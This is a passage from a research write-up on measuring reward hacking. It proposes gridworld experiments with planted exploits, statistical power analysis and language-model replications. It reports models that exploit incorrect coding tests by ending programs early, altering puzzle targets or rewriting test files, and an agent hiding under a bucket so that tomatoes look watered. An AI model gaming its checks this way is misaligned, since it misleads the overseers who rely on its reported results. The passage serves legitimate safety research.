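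Reward scale affects training partly through the optimiser, the rule that turns a network's errors into changes to the network. Larger rewards produce larger changes under plain gradient descent, but Adam, a common alternative, divides each change by the recent size of the gradients, which cancels most of the difference. Osband, Doron and colleagues (2019) trained the same agent with three optimisers in *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning*. Plain gradient descent did worst in every category, and particularly badly on tests of reward scale and generalisation. An effect of scale found with one optimiser may therefore disappear with another, or after the experimenter retunes the learning rate, which sets the size of each step.

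Changing a factor such as reward sparsity can also change how accurately an experiment detects exploitation. For example, the detectors that Shihab and colleagues used probably raised more false alarms when rewards were sparse. Experimenters can avoid this problem by planting an exploit and flagging the exact action that triggers it, as Roth and colleagues did in their text games. This takes only a simple rule, which stays the same in every condition.

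Varying many factors at once separates their effects only if the design is balanced. Karwowski and colleagues first looked for correlations in their full set of results, but they had too few results for each property, and too many properties had changed together. Their environments with random transitions had up to 512 states, for instance, while their gridworlds had at most 196, so comparing large environments with small ones partly meant comparing two types. Varying one property at a time, as they did afterwards, solves this problem but cannot show whether the effect of one property depends on another. A factorial design, in which every setting of one factor occurs equally often with every setting of the others, can show this. Karwowski and colleagues also fitted a straight line to each effect, which could miss an effect that reverses, as that of the discount factor did in the example of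 the loop and the finish. Detecting a reversal takes at least three settings of the factor.

### An environment with one planted exploit

An experiment could use two corridors that lead from a start cell, one to the intended goal and the other to an exploit. Both ends give proxy reward, but only the goal counts towards the intended objective. Each corridor has open cells, where any of the agent's four moves takes it forward, and locked cells, where one move takes it forward and the other three end the episode. The number of cells sets a corridor's length, and the number of locked cells sets how hard its end is to discover. An agent that enters a corridor with $k$ locked cells and moves at random reaches the end with probability $(1/4)^k$, whether the corridor has 10 cells or 40.

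After discounting, the gap between the best exploiting policy and the best honest policy is

$$\Delta = \gamma^{L_E} R_E - \gamma^{L_H} R_H$$

where $R$ is the reward at the end of a route, $L$ is the route's length in steps, and $E$ and $H$ stand for the exploit and the honest route. With $\gamma = 0.99$, 10 cells in each corridor, a reward of 1 for the goal and 1.2 for the exploit, the gap is $1.085 - 0.904 = 0.181$. Lengthening the honest corridor to 40 cells would raise the gap to 0.416. Raising the goal's reward to 1.35 brings it back to 0.181.

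In a richer environment, an agent might use the exploit and then finish the task. To account for this, the experimenter can add a marker to the state that records whether the exploit has occurred. Dynamic programming, such as value iteration, can then compute the best return among episodes that include the exploit and the best return among those that don't.

Keeping the gap fixed isolates a factor's effect on learning. Designers of real tasks don't adjust rewards to keep the gap fixed, so a second set of runs should leave the rewards alone and let the gap change. Comparing the two sets would show how much of the effect comes from changing which behaviour earns more.

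A full experiment would also include both positive and negative gaps. When the gap is positive, a perfect learner always exploits, so the experiment measures which conditions keep an imperfect learner from doing so. When the gap is negative, the intended behavior earns more reward, so any lasting exploitation is a failure of learning.

The main experiment could cross these settings:

| Factor | Settings |
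|---|---|
| Density | Reward only at the goal; partial credit that the agent keeps; partial credit that it repays if the attempt fails |
| Delay of the honest reward | None; 20 steps |
| Honest difficulty | 2 locked cells; 5 locked cells |
| Scale | All rewards multiplied by 1; by 100 |
| Optimiser | Plain gradient descent; Adam |

The exploit always has four locked cells, so a random agent that enters its corridor succeeds on average once in 256 attempts, compared with once in 16 on the easier honest route and once in 1,024 on the harder one. Partial credit spreads the goal's reward over the cells of the honest route, so a completed attempt is worth the same as before. The version in which the agent has to give credit back is a form of potential-based shaping. The experimenter raises the goal's reward by 22 percent to offset the delay. Multiplying all the rewards by 100 also multiplies the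 gap, so in that condition the experimenter keeps the gap fixed as a share of the rewards.

Each condition needs two controls. The first removes the reward for the exploit but keeps its corridor, so the environment stays the same size. If agents with sparse rewards still fail to learn the honest route, sparsity hinders learning in general, and a low exploit rate in the main experiment is weak evidence of safety. The second removes the reward for the goal, to measure how soon agents find the exploit when it is the only source of reward.

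*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes a control of the first kind for language models. The main environment has 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, which a model can pass by ending the program before the tests run or by recognising the test inputs. Comparison models trained on a second version, with these exploits patched, did not learn to exploit.

### Existing testbeds

*MDP Playground* (Rajan, Borja Diaz et al., 2019) generates small environments and already has most of the necessary controls. The agent earns a reward by passing through certain sequences of states. A researcher can separately set the length of the sequences, the share of them that earn a reward (the reward density), the delay before the reward arrives, and the scale of all rewards. With eight states, two of which end the episode, there are up to $6 \times 5 \times 4 = 120$ sequences of three states, and a density of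 0.25 makes 30 of them rewarding. Researchers can also choose to give partial credit for incomplete sequences. The agent keeps this reward, so turning the option on may change which policy is best.

The generator has only one reward, so no behaviour can count as an exploit. But users can supply their own rewards, and could mark a few of the rewarded sequences as exploits that earn nothing on a second, hidden score. They would also need agents that do not rescale or clip their rewards, because doing so hides most effects of reward scale. The agents that Rajan and colleagues tested rescaled or clipped theirs.

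Trends in these small environments often carry over to larger ones. Rajan and colleagues also varied factors such as delay and noise in Atari games and simulated robots, and in 19 of 24 comparisons the settings ranked similarly in the small and larger environments (a rank correlation of at least 0.7). However, these comparisons measured how well agents learn, not how often they exploit the reward.

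Osband and colleagues' test suite, bsuite, multiplies rewards by factors from 0.01 to 100, with four training runs at each level of each test. One of its exploration tests, "deep sea", is an $N \times N$ grid. The agent drops one row at each step and finds the large reward only if it moves right every time, which a random agent does with probability $2^{-N}$. Because $N$ sets both the length of the task and the chance of finding the reward, the two can't vary separately. Each move to the right also carries a penalty of $0.01/N$, which can lead the agent to turn left and end up with nothing. This counts as failure rather than exploitation because the suite scores agents on the same reward that it trains them on.

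The gridworlds by Leike and colleagues have the hidden score that the other two testbeds lack. In one of them, the agent waters tomatoes by walking over them, and each watered tomato has a 3 percent chance of drying out at every step. The reward counts the tomatoes that look watered, while the hidden score counts the ones that are. Stepping into a certain cell puts a bucket over the agent's head, which makes all the tomatoes look watered. Staying under the bucket earns the maximum reward, so the gap is positive here, whereas it is zero in the boat race.

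The gridworlds have fixed layouts and rewards, so experiments in them cannot measure how the size of the gap or the length of the exploit affects behaviour. Both algorithms that Leike and colleagues trained learned the exploits in the boat race and the tomato garden, so a factor that encourages exploitation would be hard to detect there. A new experiment would do better to start from settings under which about half the runs exploit. One of the two algorithms divided all rewards by the largest reward possible in a single step, so multiplying the rewards by ten would not have affected it.

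### What to record

The most useful single outcome to measure is the share of training runs in which the exploit becomes dominant. This could be defined as the exploit appearing in more than half of a run's episodes at five checkpoints in a row. The checkpoints should be consecutive because models sometimes use an exploit, stop, and return to it later.

Researchers should also record when each run's first exploit occurs and when the takeover begins. If a factor delays the first exploit but doesn't change the time from then until the takeover, it probably affects exploration. If the first exploit comes at the usual time but the takeover comes later, the factor probably affects reinforcement.

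Some runs will end without a takeover, and leaving them out of the average takeover time would be misleading. Suppose that in one condition all ten runs are taken over at step 60, and in another, five are taken over at step 40 and five never are. Averaging only the takeovers makes exploitation seem faster in the second condition, even though it happened in only half the runs. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, avoids this by counting runs without a takeover as lasting at least until the end.

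An experiment that varies task length needs to measure training time in both steps and episodes. A budget of one million steps allows 100,000 episodes of 10 steps but 25,000 episodes of 40 steps. If the chance of finding the exploit is the same in every episode, agents on the longer task will, on average, find it a quarter as often during training.

Karwowski and colleagues measured harm as the drop in intended return from its highest value at any level of optimisation to its value at the end, on a scale where the worst policy scores 0 and the best scores 1. If the intended return rises to 0.6 and falls to 0.1, the drop is 0.5. But if an agent goes straight for the exploit and its intended return stays at 0, the drop is also 0. The shortfall from the best honest policy captures the harm in both cases, at 0.9 for the first agent and 1 for the second. Whether the two rewards are hackable, as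 Skalse and colleagues define it, cannot serve as an outcome, because the planted exploit makes them hackable in every condition.

An exploit rate can change because of its denominator alone. On two sets of ordinary coding problems, Khalifa and colleagues counted exploits only among solutions that passed the visible tests, because otherwise a model that fails every test would seem to resist exploitation. That is reasonable for comparing models, but it can mislead when difficulty varies. Suppose that out of 100 attempts at an easy task, 60 pass honestly and 10 pass by exploiting, while on a hard task 10 pass honestly and 10 by exploiting. The rate among passing attempts rises from 14 to 50 percent, although the number of exploits is the same. A study of difficulty should report the exploit rate among all attempts as well as among passing ones.

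### Predictions that could fail

If frequent reward by itself protects against exploitation, both versions with partial credit should have fewer takeovers than the sparse version. If the protection comes from rewarding honest attempts that fall short, only the version in which agents keep the credit should have fewer. Equal results for the sparse version and the version with repayment would refute the first idea, and equal results for all three would refute both. The argument that dense rewards encourage exploitation depends on agents collecting the extra rewards instead of finishing. The partial credit here always adds up to less than the exploit earns, so by that argument takeovers should increase only if agents can collect the credit repeatedly. An increase without repetition would need another explanation.

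If delay matters only through discounting, delaying the honest reward and enlarging it to offset the discounting should not change the number of takeovers. More takeovers would show that agents also have trouble learning from late rewards.

To test the effect of the optimisation horizon, an experiment has to vary the discount factor and let the difference in discounted return between the exploit and the intended route change with it. Suppose the exploit takes 40 steps and earns 1.2, while the intended route takes 10 steps and earns 1. The intended route is worth more at a discount factor of 0.99 (0.90 against 0.80), but the exploit is worth more at 0.999 (1.15 against 0.99). A second version of the experiment can swap the routes' lengths and rewards, so that the intended route is worth more at the longer horizon. If the timing of rewards explains the effect, raising the discount factor should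 increase exploitation in the first version and reduce it in the second. If a longer horizon encourages exploitation for some other reason, exploitation should increase in both.

To test the effect of task length, the experimenter could add 30 open cells to both corridors and adjust the rewards to offset the extra discounting. An increase in takeovers would suggest that length itself encourages exploitation, while no change would suggest that difficulty and weak checks explain the earlier findings. Another version could put an entrance to the exploit at every cell of the honest corridor. If longer tasks only offer more opportunities to exploit, the chance of exploiting at each entrance should stay the same as the corridor grows.

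If making the honest route harder doesn't lead to more takeovers, that is evidence against the explanation based on relative difficulty. An experiment can also make both corridors harder without changing their relative difficulty. A random agent is 16 times as likely to complete the honest route as the exploit when the honest route has two locked cells and the exploit has four, and also when they have three and five. If the share of takeovers is clearly higher with three and five, absolute difficulty matters too.

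If reward scale affects exploitation only by changing the size of the updates, the effect should disappear when the experimenter retunes the learning rate for each scale, and it should be small with Adam even without retuning. An effect that persists in both cases would refute this explanation, provided that nothing else in training, such as a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, stays fixed in size as the reward scale changes.

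### How many runs

Wong and colleagues found takeovers in 60 percent of runs on easier problems and 100 percent on harder ones. If this had been six runs out of ten against ten out of ten, chance would remain a possible explanation. Fisher's exact test asks how often the four runs that escaped would all fall in the same group if difficulty made no difference:

$$p = 2 \times \binom{10}{4} \Big/ \binom{20}{4} = \frac{420}{4845} \approx 0.09$$

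The difference is not significant at the usual 0.05 threshold. A common method gives a 95 percent interval of about 4 to 69 percentage points, so the true effect could be very small or very large.

To distinguish a takeover share of 60 percent from one of 90 percent with 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of a significant result if the difference is real, a study needs about 32 runs in each group:

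$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2} \approx 32$$

where $p_1 = 0.6$, $p_2 = 0.9$ and $\bar{p}$ is their average. Fisher's test is more cautious and needs about 38. With ten runs in each group, it would detect this difference only about 15 percent of the time.

Most studies in the field are smaller than this. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) note in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* that 3 to 10 runs are typical. They trained five algorithms 100 times on each of 26 Atari games and found that reliable median scores took 50 to 100 runs, more than the 20 or 30 that many researchers consider enough. They recommend reporting intervals instead of significance tests, partly because researchers often take a non-significant result to mean there is no effect.

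Showing that a factor has no meaningful effect requires an equivalence test. The researcher decides how large a difference would matter, say 10 percentage points, and checks whether the 90 percent confidence interval for the difference lies within that margin. If 16 of 32 runs are taken over in each of two groups, the observed difference is zero, but the interval extends about 21 points either way. Showing equivalence to within 10 points would take about 430 runs per group, and to within 20 points about 107. An experiment with five runs per condition therefore can't show that any of these factors is harmless.

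The unit in these calculations is the training run, because all the episodes in a run come from the same learned policy. Suppose a researcher tests ten trained agents on 1,000 episodes each. If the correlation between episodes from the same agent is 0.9, the 10,000 episodes carry only as much information as

$$\frac{10{,}000}{1 + 999 \times 0.9} \approx 11$$

independent ones. Treating them as 10,000 separate observations would make almost any difference look significant.

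Agarwal and colleagues also recommend summarising scores by the interquartile mean, which drops the top and bottom quarters of the runs. This makes comparisons of performance more stable, but it can hide exploitation. If 16 of 20 runs score 50 on the intended objective and the other four score 0 because they exploit the reward, the ordinary mean is 40 and the interquartile mean is 50. The performance profile, which they also recommend, is better for detecting exploitation because it plots the share of runs that score above each value, so the four bad runs stay visible. Leike and colleagues dropped the worst quarter of their 20 runs because one algorithm was unstable. Dropping the worst runs can make exploitation look more common than it is. If 12 of 20 runs exploit, three behave as intended and five learn nothing, dropping those five raises the share that exploit from 60 to 80 percent.

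A factorial design needs fewer runs because each run provides data on every factor. Eight runs of each of the 48 combinations in the table above make 384 runs, with at least 128 on each side of any comparison between two settings. Detecting whether one factor changes the effect of another takes about four times as many runs as detecting an effect of the same size for a single factor, and 384 runs are enough to detect a difference of 30 points. The two controls raise the total to 1,152 runs. A run of 20,000 steps took Rajan and colleagues about 35 seconds on one laptop core, so the whole experiment would take about 11 hours. Longer runs would take proportionally more time, but the experiment would still need little computing.

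Five factors and four outcomes give 20 effects to test. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 0.05 level is about 64 percent. Choosing the share of takeovers as the main outcome before the experiment reduces this risk.

### Repeating the main comparisons in language models

The full design would be too expensive to run on language models, but a smaller experiment could repeat its comparisons of reward density, the difficulty of solving the task honestly, and relative reward size. *Countdown-Code* is a good starting point because it has an exact hidden score. Adding numbers to each puzzle would make it harder, and giving partial credit for an expression that uses every number once but misses the target would make the reward denser. All the runs would start from the same model, fine-tuned on a fixed number of examples with a fixed share of exploits,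 so that the exploit is equally common at the start.

Making only the test file read-only would not remove the exploit from the control for both models. Qwen2.5-3B, which learned to exploit through reinforcement learning alone, always did so by changing the puzzle's target and never touched the test file. The larger Qwen2.5-7B, which was first fine-tuned on examples that included some exploits, almost always rewrote the test.

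The settings used to generate the answers also have to match. The 7-billion-parameter model exploited in 96.3 percent of attempts when Khalifa and colleagues always took its most likely next word, and in 85 percent when they sampled from its full range of predictions. The smaller model's rate was about 60 percent with both methods.

Relative reward size is simpler to study in Prime Intellect's keyword experiments. The two weights in their reward add up to 1, so raising the planted word's weight from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the visible task's weight from 0.9 to 0.8 and raises the ratio of the first to the second from 0.11 to 0.25. This ratio is the quantity to report, because group relative policy optimisation cancels the overall scale of the reward.

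The same setup could test whether the number of reward components matters. An experimenter could compare an average over three writing constraints with an average over nine, choosing the constraints so that the untrained model's scores have about the same mean and spread on both. If the word takes over sooner with nine, extra components make an existing exploit more attractive. The comparison wouldn't show whether they also create new exploits.

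One of Prime Intellect's runs took about 30 minutes and cost $0.64, so comparing two groups of 32 runs would cost about $41. That comparison could show whether the differences Prime Intellect found between single runs were due to chance.

Where no exact score exists, researchers have to test the detector separately in each condition. Khalifa and colleagues used a language model to look for exploits in solutions to ordinary coding problems and compared its judgments with human ones. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.60 to 0.81. If the model and a human reader each flag 20 percent of solutions, a kappa of 0.60 means they disagree on about 13 percent of solutions and the human would reject about a third of the model's flags. If such errors were more common in one condition than another, they could create a difference of several percentage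 points in the measured exploitation rates. People should therefore label a random sample of solutions from every condition, without knowing which condition each came from.
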